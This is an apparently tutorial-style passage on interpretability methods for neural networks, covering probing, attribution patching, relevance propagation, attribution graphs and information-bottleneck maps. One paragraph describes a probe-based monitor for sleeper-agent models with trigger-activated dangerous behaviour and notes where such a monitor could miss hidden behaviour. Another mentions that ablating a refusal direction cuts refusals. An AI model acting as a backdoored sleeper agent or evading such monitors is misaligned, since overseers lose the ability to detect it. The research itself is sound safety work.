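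Amnesic probing tests for use by deleting what the probe found. For a linear probe with direction w, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

which removes the component along w, and lets the model continue. If its performance drops substantially, the deleted component contributed to it. The refusal of harmful requests is a clear case. Pierucci and colleagues report that Arditi and colleagues found a direction in activation space associated with refusing. Removing it substantially reduced refusals, and adding it increased them.

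A deletion that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a layer holds two copies of a bit and the later layers use only the second. A probe that relies on the first copy is always right, but deleting its direction has no effect. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced amnesic probing in 2021, therefore repeatedly fitted a new probe and deleted its direction until linear probes could no longer recover the information. In this example, that would eventually remove the second copy and change the output. Even so, the information may survive in a nonlinear form or reach the output by another route. Deletion can also damage other properties that share the same directions, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that the model used the deleted information.

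A researcher can also pair a probe with activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. If h₁ comes from a positive review and h₂ from a negative one, the patched activation is

h₂ + ((h₁ − h₂) · w / ‖w‖²) w.

If patching makes the model treat the negative review as positive, then changing the component that the probe identified is enough to shift the output, at least at that layer and position. Deletion tests whether the model needs the information. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once.

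The Jacobian lens also uses derivatives, but to estimate which words an activation tends to promote. It averages the derivative of the final hidden state with respect to an earlier one over many prompts and positions, then converts the result into token scores. Barez and colleagues report that it is most informative in the middle of the network, at roughly 38% to 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Averaging can miss effects that have opposite signs in different prompts, just as the average gradient of XOR is zero. However, researchers can directly test what the lens's directions do by using them to steer the model.

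A probe can mislead even when it is used with interventions. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen causal model. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes, control tasks, and repeated runs with different seeds and data splits.

For some purposes, the information only needs to be present. An attacker who recovers a private detail from the logits doesn't need the model to have used it, and neither does a monitor that only has to raise an alarm. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built such a monitor for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave dangerously when a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. They used pairs of prompts in which the assistant answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous,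 and subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other. Projecting new activations onto the resulting direction distinguished triggered from ordinary behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The researchers attributed this to the trigger's large effect on the activations, which let many directions separate the two groups. The same monitor might miss a hidden behaviour that changed the activations less.

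## Running gradient-based attribution on a generative model

Replacing an activation shows whether a model uses it, but a large language model has too many activations to test one by one. Gradient-based attribution estimates the effects of all of them at once, and the same calculation can score the words of a prompt. Before running it, the user has to choose which number to differentiate, which baseline to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, and what to score.

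### Choosing the number to differentiate

For text, gradient-based attribution is usually applied to the log-probability of a token the model produced, or to the sum of these over a whole answer. It can also be applied to the difference between the log-probabilities of two tokens. After "The capital of France is", the word "capital" makes both "Paris" and "Rome" more likely, so it can receive a lot of credit for "Paris" alone. It should receive much less credit for the difference between the two, which depends mainly on "France".

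The difference in log-probabilities also avoids one kind of saturation. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits f₁ = 10 and f₂ = 0. The derivative of log p₁ with respect to f₁ is 1 − p₁, or about 0.00005, because p₁ is almost 1. But log p₁ − log p₂ equals f₁ − f₂, so its derivative with respect to f₁ is 1 whatever the value of p₁.

A single logit is a poor choice, for a reason that Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove in a few lines. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

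pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), so no probability changes. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. If f₁ = 2x₁ and f₂ = 0, the gradient of f₁ is (2, 0). Adding 5x₂ to both logits changes this gradient to (2, 5), although x₂ still has no effect on any prediction. The proof concerns classifiers, but it also applies to next-token prediction, which uses the same softmax.

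The gradients of log-probabilities and of differences between logits do not change, because the added function cancels out. But even these gradients can be very different in two models with nearly identical predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a tiny, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. Ordinary training may never produce such a ripple. Integrated Gradients is less sensitive to it. With a single input, its score depends only on the output at the two ends of the path, so the ripple could change it by at most 0.002.

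Images have no equally natural number to differentiate. One option is to pass the generated image to a second network and differentiate the probability that network assigns to an answer such as "the door is red". The attribution scores then describe both networks, so a mistake by the second one can look like a property of the generator.

### The reference, the path and what receives the scores

Since a word cannot change by a small amount, programs differentiate with respect to the vector that represents each token. Multiplying the gradient by the vector's change from a reference and adding up the entries gives one score per token. A reference of all zeros is simple but corresponds to no word. Using a second prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is", as the reference makes the comparison more specific, if the two prompts have matching token positions. A point halfway between the vectors for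 "France" and "Italy" still corresponds to no word.

Scores can also go to internal components, such as neurons and attention modules, or to training examples. For training examples, the ideal measurement would be to retrain the model without one example and see how a chosen output changes. This is far too expensive to repeat for every example, so influence functions estimate the result, apart from sign and scale, as

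gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the network's weights, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and gᵥ is the gradient of the chosen output. The product H⁻¹gᵢ approximates how the weights would shift if the example counted for more or less. To test such scores, researchers retrain models on random subsets of the data and check whether the scores predict the ranking of the models' outputs. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, came close to gradient-based methods on this test by comparing patches of generated and training images, without using the model. A good result therefore doesn't prove that the gradients contain anything specific to the network. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, add that a single score doesn't show how a training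 image influenced the output. For a generated watercolour of a dog, one training image may have contributed the dog and another the style, yet both could receive the same score.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching swaps one activation, a, for its value a′ from another prompt. If M is the chosen number, the true effect of the swap is M(a′) − M(a). Attribution patching replaces this with a first-order estimate:

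(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

with the gradient taken at the original activation a. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each of them would take a separate run, whereas attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them.

The estimate is more accurate when the function is closer to linear between a and a′. Suppose an attention module divides its weight between two positions. The weight on one of them is σ(s), where σ is the sigmoid function and s is the difference between the two attention scores. Let the output be M = 4σ(s).

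| Swap | Slope of M before the swap | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| s from 0.2 to −0.2 | 0.99 | −0.396 | −0.399 |
| s from 8 to −2 | 0.0013 | −0.013 | −3.52 |

When attention is nearly evenly divided, the curve is almost straight and the estimate is correct to within 1%. At s = 8, the attention is saturated, with almost all of the weight on one position, and the estimate misses more than 99% of the effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule that a small attention weight α becomes large only after the score has changed by about ln(1/α). Here the other position starts with a weight of about 0.0003, so the score has to change by about 8. The error also depends on which prompt the gradient is computed on. For the reverse swap, from −2 to 8, the estimate is 4.20 and the true effect is 3.52.

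Kramár and colleagues fix this problem by computing the new attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. In the example, the weight changes by −0.88, and multiplying by 4 gives the right answer of −3.52. For all the scores in a model, this adds less computation than two forward passes.

They also found that important components can disappear from the ranking because their direct and indirect effects cancel. Suppose a swap raises M by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a total of +1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 25% too large, the estimated total is zero. To catch such cases, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradients through that layer, and average the absolute values. In a pass that blocks the indirect route, the component in this example would score 5.

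Even with these corrections, Kramár and colleagues treat attribution patching as a filter. They rank components by estimated effect, then actually patch the top-ranked ones to remove false positives. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical upper bound on the size of any effects the ranking missed.

### How accurate the estimates are, and how to improve them

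Tests against real patching have given mixed results. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to connections between components and found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. A ranking can still be useful when the sizes are wrong, and the paper's main claim is that attribution patching beats a slower method at finding circuits.

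*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on two models that control robots from images and instructions. On one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Attribution patching predicted that changing directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any kind of change, but the true effect was negative. The paper concludes that success on one model does not justify trusting the method on another.

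Averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations, as in Integrated Gradients, improves the estimate. In the saturated example, averaging five gradients, at scores of 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1, gives −3.57, close to the true −3.52. A single gradient at the midpoint gives −1.81, much better than −0.013 but only about half the true effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, midpoint gradients came close to the true effects, probably because its swaps rarely crossed such a sharp bend.

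Following a separate path for each component removes much of the speed advantage. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the cost at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters. They propose adding the next term of the Taylor series:

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a),

where H now holds the second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. The size of the new term divided by the size of the original estimate serves as a reliability score. A value well below 1 suggests that the original estimate is accurate, while a value near 1 or higher means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The user can then correct only the components with high scores.

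In the saturated example, the reliability score is 5, which correctly marks the estimate as unreliable. But the corrected value is only −0.08, because the curve is so flat at the starting point that its second derivative is tiny too. Dividing the swap into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives −3.80. Zhang and Wang also recommend smaller steps for large changes, and using five steps reduced their error on the language model Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%. A high reliability score is stronger evidence of a bad estimate than a low score is of a good one, because a function can be flat and straight at the starting point and bend sharply further on.

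They also found that the curvature of the whole network between a component and the output was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for one nonlinearity, as Kramár's group does for attention, works perfectly in the example only because everything after the attention weight is linear.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but it passes on shares of the output, called relevance, instead of slopes. If a unit adds up inputs aᵢ with weights wᵢ, input i receives the fraction aᵢwᵢ / Σₖ aₖwₖ of the unit's relevance. For inputs of 1 and 3 with weights of 2 and 1, the sum is 5, so a relevance of 5 splits into 2 and 3. Repeating this layer by layer divides the output among the network's inputs while keeping the total the same. In the earlier flat-topped example,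 min(x, 1) at x = 2, the input would receive the full output of 1 even though the slope is zero.

Transformers need special rules because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If the output is the product of an attention weight A and a value v, gradient times input assigns A · v to each of them, so the total is twice the output. A propagation rule can make the total equal the output by assigning half of A · v to each factor, or by treating the attention weight as a constant and assigning all of A · v to the value. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that reads text in sequence and keeps a running summary, contains similar products.

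*Making ML models more transparent*, a summary by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes new propagation rules for both architectures. The researchers used them to check whether Mamba uses its ability to handle long texts, and found that it sometimes draws on information from several thousand words earlier, such as the mention of a particular year. Replacing the distant passage and generating the text again would test this directly.

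An extension called BiLRP scores pairs of features to explain why a network represents two images as similar. One network correctly treated rotated copies of an image as similar, but relied on a small circle in the centre that the rotation left unchanged. An ordinary heat map for one image could not show this match, because the similarity depends on both images.

### Attribution graphs

Scores for individual components do not show how one component affects the next. Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace these connections for a single prompt. They train a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks, built from features that are easier to interpret because only a few are active at a time. They then fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run on the prompt.

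With these values fixed, each feature affects the input of later features linearly. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later feature's input is therefore exactly its activation multiplied by the derivative of that input, without a Taylor approximation. The graph connects features by these contributions, from the prompt to the output token. For example, for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it can show a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin".

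This exactness applies only to the replacement model on that prompt. Extra nodes in the graph stand for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce, and if they contribute a lot, the graph leaves much of the computation unexplained. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to one word instead of another. The exact contributions also don't predict what happens when someone switches a feature off, since later features may then cross their activation thresholds and the attention weights may change. Researchers therefore need to test the important paths by intervening in the original model.

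### Gradients through many denoising steps

In a diffusion model, the gradient of the finished picture with respect to an early step is, by the chain rule, a product of one matrix of derivatives for each step in between. Over a 28-step run, a small change at the start would grow about 165 times if every step stretched it by a factor of 1.2, and would shrink to about 0.2% of its size if every step multiplied it by 0.8. Real steps stretch changes in some directions and shrink them in others, and the stretching is greatest around the moments when a feature of the picture is settled. A gradient from such a moment may be correct but hold only for very small changes. Computing the gradient also requires storing or recomputing the activations of every step.

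One solution is to build a denoiser that comes with its own decomposition. A B-cos unit computes

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · ŵᵀx,

where ŵ is the weight vector w scaled to length 1, and B is usually greater than 1. The cosine reduces the output when the input and the weights point in different directions. For a given input, the cosine is just a number, so the unit is a weighted sum with no added constant. With B = 2, x = (3, 4) and ŵ = (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.96 and each input contributes 2.3 to the output of 4.6. A whole network of such units reduces to a single matrix W(x) for each input x, with W(x)x as its output. A backward pass collects these weights instead of slopes, so the result divides up the picture that the model produced and does not predict how a small change would spread.

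Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a B-cos network in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*. They used a sampling method that adds no new noise between steps, and bypassed most of the text encoder so that each token's vector represented only that token. They trained the model on 100,000 captioned 64-by-64-pixel images of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. One backward pass then gives the share of the picture that comes from each token. Averaged across the captions, this share was 27.8% for "flamingo", 20.6% for "banana" and 3.0% for "a".

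The decomposition is slightly incomplete because the noisy image and the time step also enter the denoiser and act like added constants. To check how much this matters, the researchers rebuilt a picture of a penguin from the token contributions alone. The result was noticeably too dark, but it closely matched the original after they rescaled each colour value against its complement. That picture took only four denoising steps, so the check is weak evidence about longer runs.

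They suggest using the shares to detect missing objects. In one picture, the prompt asked for a shark but none appeared, and "shark" had a share of 0.18%. But the score adds up contributions over all pixels and colour channels before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects cancel. The model represents red both as r and as 1 − r, so a word that raised one and lowered the other by the same amount would score zero despite changing the colour. Image quality was also lower than with ordinary networks. And because the method requires training a new model, it can't explain an existing one.

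Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) avoid the long gradient path differently in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the activations at one intermediate step of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. This extends LatentQA, the question-answering method for language models. Because this language model is differentiable, its answer can be the number to differentiate, and the gradient has to pass through only the language model and one denoising step.

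To find the components behind a door's colour, for example, they generated two pictures from the same noise, one with "red door" in the prompt and one with "blue door". The number M was the difference between the log-likelihoods of the reader's answers for the two pictures. They then used the Integrated Gradients variant of attribution patching:

score of component c = (w_c − w′_c) · average of ∂M/∂w_c along the path,

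where w_c and w′_c are the component's outputs in the two runs. The path runs between the two sets of inputs to the denoiser at step 6, and 32 points along it served for all 1,375 components. This is much cheaper than a separate path for each component. The price is that every component changes along the path, so a score need not equal the effect of swapping one component alone.

As a direct test, they replaced the highest-scoring components' outputs with those from the other run at every denoising step. Another AI model judged whether the new picture had the other run's attribute. The table gives the success rate over five attributes, including door colour, saturation and wetness.

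| How they chose the components | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Gradients through a vision-language model | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradients through the activation reader | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

The vision-language model worked from a picture decoded at the same early step, when many details are still blurred. The comparison with random components is strong evidence that the scores find components that matter, but weaker evidence that these components are specific to the attribute. The two prompts differ only in the attribute, so a component that carries the whole prompt would also pass the test. Feed-forward networks in the early blocks did score highly for every attribute, although success also rose as the researchers added lower-ranked components, which varied more between attributes.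 With 16 pairs of prompts per attribute, each percentage is probably based on about 80 pictures. Yamamoto and colleagues trained the reader for only one image generator and did not check the AI judge against human ratings.

### Why a convincing map may describe the data

If the gradients of logits can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often highlight recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier also contains an unintended generative model. The formula

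p(x, y = i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, defines a joint distribution of images and classes. Bayes' rule applied to this distribution gives back the classifier's usual softmax probabilities. The gradient of logit fᵢ is then the gradient of log p(x | y = i), the score function that a diffusion model learns on purpose. Gradients would look sensible when this hidden model resembles the real distribution of images, whether or not they reflect how the network tells classes apart.

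They tested this by training versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an added objective that improves the hidden model, another had one that damages it, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by following each network's gradients and checked whether a separate classifier could recognise them.

| Version | Accuracy as a classifier | Generated images recognised |
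|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Improved hidden model | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Damaged hidden model | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The gradient maps looked clearer for the two versions with the best images and noisiest for the damaged version. The clearer maps were also better than the standard network's own map at identifying pixels that the standard network did not need. This is easier to explain if a gradient map mainly shows where the objects in the photographs are than if it mainly describes the network's computation.

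*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues) reaches a compatible conclusion by measuring how much of an attribution map points in directions that keep an image realistic. On digits generated by a β-TCVAE decoder, for which these directions are known exactly, this share averaged 0.31 for the gradients of an ordinary classifier, 0.68 for those of a classifier trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, and about 0.1 for random noise. When people compared the realistic part of a map with the rest, they judged the realistic part clearer in all 580 comparisons. The paper does not claim that this makes such maps good explanations of the network.

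Srinivas and Fleuret advise avoiding logit gradients, or at least using them only on networks trained with one of the two helpful objectives. Taking the difference between two logits is often a simpler remedy, because anything the hidden model adds to both classes cancels.

### What complete and linear methods cannot answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives another result, which applies even when the user has chosen a sensible number to differentiate. It concerns methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would receive from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

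The core of the proof is visible with one input. Completeness then forces the score to be f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. Take x = 1, x′ = 0 and two models:

f(x) = x and h(x) = min(1.5x, 2 − x).

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so both receive a score of 1. But at x = 1, a small increase in the input raises f and lowers h. More generally, whatever the function's behaviour near x, we can adjust it further away, where the baseline lies, to produce any score. With several inputs, linearity lets us do this for one input at a time.

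Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a statement about guessing. Suppose a user wants to decide from the score whether an increase in the input raises or lowers the output. Let the sensitivity be the chance of recognising a falling output, and the specificity the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves one half for both, and no rule based on the score can do better on this measure. The theorem requires that the baseline lie outside the region of interest and that the model family be flexible enough to include such counterexamples, as neural networks are.

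Attribution scores can also mislead on models that were not built as worst cases. In a simple family of models, axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope in between 25% and 50% of models, for suitable baselines. Further tests used ten networks trained on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. These tests changed individual inputs in 20 examples per network and compared the results with what the scores suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of them. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. None of the networks was a generative model, and single pixels are unusually weak inputs, so the result for words in a prompt could be different.

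Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a plain gradient always reveals whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, while complete and linear methods can fail even at this narrower task. Integrated Gradients still validly divides the change in output from the baseline among the inputs, but a positive score does not guarantee that increasing an input would raise the output.

Scoring groups of inputs can also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single inputs fail even on simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and argues that this is more surprising than a failure on highly flexible models. It also proves a positive result for group scores. This fits the earlier XOR example, where no pair of separate scores could describe the effects of removing either input and of removing both. However, the user then has to find the right groups.

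The most reliable alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed to detect an effect of a given size, for a model whose output can't change faster than a known rate. In their example, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect with over 90% probability whether a 5% change in ten pixels can alter the output by more than 1%. For one pixel, the same formula gives a 92% probability after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may act together.

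Removing each word of a ten-word prompt in turn, with 20 different starting noises, requires generating 200 pictures in addition to the 20 originals. Testing every combination of the ten words would require more than 20,000. Using gradient scores to choose which combinations to try first can reduce this number, although the scores may miss a combination like XOR.

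## Combining information limits with gradients

Gradients can also help find an explanation measured in bits. Information bottleneck attribution uses gradient descent to find how much of a hidden layer it can replace with noise without changing the network's answer. The resulting map shows how many bits remain at each position. Later methods extend this to models that match images with text. Of two related ideas, one applies information limits to the path of Integrated Gradients and the other to a network's weights.

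### Adding noise until little information remains

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, apply the information bottleneck to one image at a time in an image classifier that has already finished training. They choose a hidden layer and measure the mean and standard deviation of each of its units over many images. For the image they want to explain, they replace each activation r with

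z = λr + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the unit. The mask value λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at 0 only noise passes. They fit a separate λ for every unit by minimising

classification loss + β × information let through,

where the classification loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class.

At the start, every λ is about 0.993, so the network runs almost normally. Ten steps of gradient descent then adjust the mask, and each step uses ten copies of the image with different noise. Slightly blurring the mask prevents a grid pattern. Finally, the program sums the information across channels at each position and enlarges the map to the size of the image. It uses gradients only to adjust the mask, not as values in the map.

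The information let through by one unit is a KL divergence between two Gaussians, the distribution of z for this image and the distribution of the noise. If the activation is s standard deviations from its mean, this is

[½((1 − λ)² + λ²s² − 1) − ln(1 − λ)] / ln 2 bits.

For s = 1, a mask value of λ = 0.5 lets through 0.64 bits, and λ = 0.9 lets through 3.19 bits. The score also depends on how unusual the activation is. At λ = 0.5, it rises to 1.18 bits for s = 2. This noise is present when the network produces its answer, unlike the noise assumed in the dispute over compression.

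The figure is an upper bound on the mutual information between the original and the noisy layer. Calculating it exactly would require the distribution of z over all images, which nobody can compute, so the formula uses a Gaussian with independent units instead. This adds the KL divergence between the real distribution and the Gaussian, and that divergence is never negative. For example, if a unit's activations are Gaussian and λ is 0.5 for every image, the true information is 0.5 bits, but the formula averages 0.64. If two such units are copies of each other but receive separate noise, the true total is 0.79 bits, but the formula gives 1.28.

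A low score is therefore more trustworthy than a high one. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the network does not need a region with zero bits for its prediction. This holds only if the network still gives the right answer with the noise added. Even then, the original network may use the region. For example, if a picture contains two dogs, the mask may discard one because the other is enough for the prediction. The conclusion also applies to positions in the hidden layer rather than to pixels, and neighbouring positions may carry information from the same pixels.

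### Choosing β and the layer

A larger β lets less information through. The table shows how often the ResNet-50 classifier gave the correct label at each value of β, where k is the number of units in the layer.

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 76.0% |
| β = 1/k | 100% |
| β = 10/k | 98.4% |
| β = 100/k | 42.7% |

The information let through fell by 92% between the smallest and largest β in the table. At β = 1,000/k, no useful information remained and the map was uniform.

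The noisy network can be more accurate than the original because the fitting procedure uses the correct label and can remove evidence for other classes. For most of the images that ResNet-50 originally got wrong, the map therefore shows information that could support the right answer. Someone investigating a mistake should use the model's own prediction as the target. In a second version of the method, a trained network predicts the mask without receiving the label. Its accuracy at β = 10/k was 66.0%.

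Later layers give blurrier maps because their coarser grids have to be stretched over the image. With the bottleneck at a middle layer of ResNet-50 and β = 10/k, 62.0% of its highest-scoring pixels fell inside the box around the labelled object, compared with 37.2% for Integrated Gradients and 16.7% for random scores. The bottleneck also did better on deletion tests. As with segmentation, though, the box test favours maps that cover the whole object.

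### From image classifiers to text and image–text models

In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a BERT model fine-tuned for classification. They placed the bottleneck after the ninth of its 12 layers and removed the 11% of tokens with the highest scores. On film reviews, the probability of the original class fell by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients. On news articles, Integrated Gradients did slightly better, with a drop of 0.036 compared with 0.029 for the bottleneck.

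On the film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most useful maps. Attention moves information between positions, so a high score at "film" in layer 9 may reflect information from "dull". With a very small β, the results were similar to those from using activation size as the score, so the bottleneck added little.

CLIP, which turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, has no class label for the bottleneck to preserve. M2IB, introduced by Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, uses the caption's vector instead. For the image, it maximises

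I(Z; E) − β I(Z; X),

where X is the image, Z its noisy hidden layer and E the caption's vector. In practice, the first term becomes the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which measures how closely their directions agree. A second mask, for the words, uses the image's vector as its target.

On web images, weighting each pixel by its M2IB score raised the similarity to the caption in 41.6% of cases, compared with 23.0% for a plain gradient map. On chest X-rays, overlap with the areas experts marked was only slightly better, at 22.6% against 21.6%. For text, methods that try many masks did better on some measures, because short captions have few combinations to test. Wang and colleagues warn that M2IB is sensitive to its settings. The highlighted area sometimes covers only part of a bridge or the sea, and a smaller β enlarges it, so its size depends partly on the user's choice of β.

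### When the caption does not match the image

M2IB treats every caption as a suitable target, even one that has nothing to do with the picture. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, show that the standard objective still produces an explanation in such cases. Let φ be the share of pairs that match and let S record which kind of pair each one is. The information that the bottleneck tries to preserve about the other item, Y, then splits into three parts:

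I(Z; Y) = φ I_match(Z; Y) + (1 − φ) I_mismatch(Z; Y) + I(Z; Y; S).

The first two parts are the contributions from matched and mismatched pairs. The third is the difference between the information in the mixture and the average information once S is known, and it can be negative. Maximising the total favours increases in all three. For instance, if a shop puts "free delivery" under every photograph of shoes, preserving shoes for that caption raises the total.

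This explains only part of the problem. If captions were paired with images at random, the two would share no information and the second part would be zero. But M2IB fits a new mask to each pair, so it would still highlight whichever regions happened to bring the image closest to its caption.

The remedy, called TIB, reduces the pressure to match unreliable pairs. It starts from a Gaussian prediction of the caption's vector y, with a variance σ² for each pair, and minimises

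(d/2) ln σ² + ‖y − μ(z)‖² / (2σ²) + β × information let through,

where d is the length of the vector and μ(z) is the prediction. A higher variance makes a poor match cost less, while the first term prevents the variance from growing without limit. If the squared error stays fixed at e, the best variance is e/d, so a pair with four times the error receives a quarter of the weight. The compression term can then remove more of the map. TIB also scales the noise by σ, and its final version softens the weighting to keep training stable.

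Huang and colleagues tested whether a high variance could just mean that a correct caption is hard to match. They had a language model rewrite captions more indirectly, for example describing a bus station as a transit hub full of travellers. The variance for these captions fell with more optimisation steps and larger models, but stayed high for mismatched ones. This is reasonable evidence that the variance reflects more than how hard a caption is to match.

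They then measured how much each map overlapped the correct object, both for accurate captions and for two kinds of artificially misaligned captions. Fast-IG is a faster method related to Integrated Gradients.

| Caption | Fast-IG | M2IB | TIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 11.9% | 14.2% | 16.3% |
| Selective bias | 9.8% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| Perturbation bias | 7.1% | 8.7% | 11.8% |

TIB had the highest overlap in each case, but a map can score well on this test by finding the object even when the caption is wrong. The test doesn't measure whether the map fades when it should, and the evidence that it does is mainly example pictures. The variance may be just as useful for deciding which pairs to leave unexplained. When the researchers excluded the 20% of pairs with the highest variance, TIB's overlap on accurate captions rose from 16.3% to 18.1%. They acknowledge that dividing pairs into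 matched and mismatched is a simplification, because real captions can match in part.

### Revealing the input gradually

Another way to avoid choosing β is to open the bottleneck gradually and add up the effects along the way. NIB, one of the methods Huang and colleagues used for comparison, does this with a hidden layer. Reveal-IG does something similar with the input, using the path of narrowing distributions described earlier. For images, Murphy and Shrestha start with a Gaussian for every colour value, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a normalised scale. By the end of the path, the mean is the actual value and the standard deviation is 0.25. For a value one standard deviation from the mean, the final distribution provides about 2 bits of information, by the same KL calculation as before.

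Let G be the model's average output over the current distribution. The score of colour value i is

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂μᵢ · dμᵢ/dt + ∂G/∂ℓᵢ · dℓᵢ/dt) dt,

where t is the progress along the path, μᵢ is the mean and ℓᵢ is the logarithm of the variance. The scores are in the units of the model's output and have a sign, so a word such as "information" in descriptions of this method refers only to the path.

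The XOR formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is linear in each input separately, so its average over independent inputs depends only on their means, not on the rest of their distributions. If the means move in a straight line from (½, ½) to (1, 1), each input scores −¼, the same as with Integrated Gradients from the same baseline. Murphy and Shrestha found that the two methods gave closely related maps for an XOR-like function. On checkerboard patterns, both emphasised edges and corners, but to different degrees.

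The methods differed most on a function made of rings around the origin. Integrated Gradients showed the same distortion there as it had with the moving bump. Reveal-IG showed much less distortion, because its broad early distributions average over structure near the baseline. SHAP showed more patterns aligned with the axes because it reveals each input in a single step. Dividing that step into smaller ones reduced these patterns.

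Murphy and Shrestha also compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They computed the first row of the table using only the images with suitable object outlines. The last row combines the effects of restoring and deleting pixels in order of their positive scores.

| Measure | ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50, Reveal-IG | ViT, Integrated Gradients | ViT, Reveal-IG |
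|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive score on the object | 51.8% | 59.6% | 47.1% | 55.5% |
| Correlation with the effect of removing random pixels | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Restoring minus deleting pixels | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Reveal-IG did better on every row, especially the last, which depends on the signs of the scores. A correlation of 0.08 is still very low, although Schulz and colleagues also found low values for every method when they removed single pixels instead of blocks. Reveal-IG was also slower, taking about 1.1 seconds to produce a map for ResNet-50 instead of 0.165.

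The results for regression on tabular data were mixed. On all three datasets, a version of SHAP predicted the direction of changes in the output better than Reveal-IG did. But when the researchers changed the inputs slightly, Reveal-IG's scores changed less than half as much as those of Integrated Gradients. The distributions treat all inputs as independent, so they can still combine values that rarely occur together.

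### Dividing the weights into short descriptions

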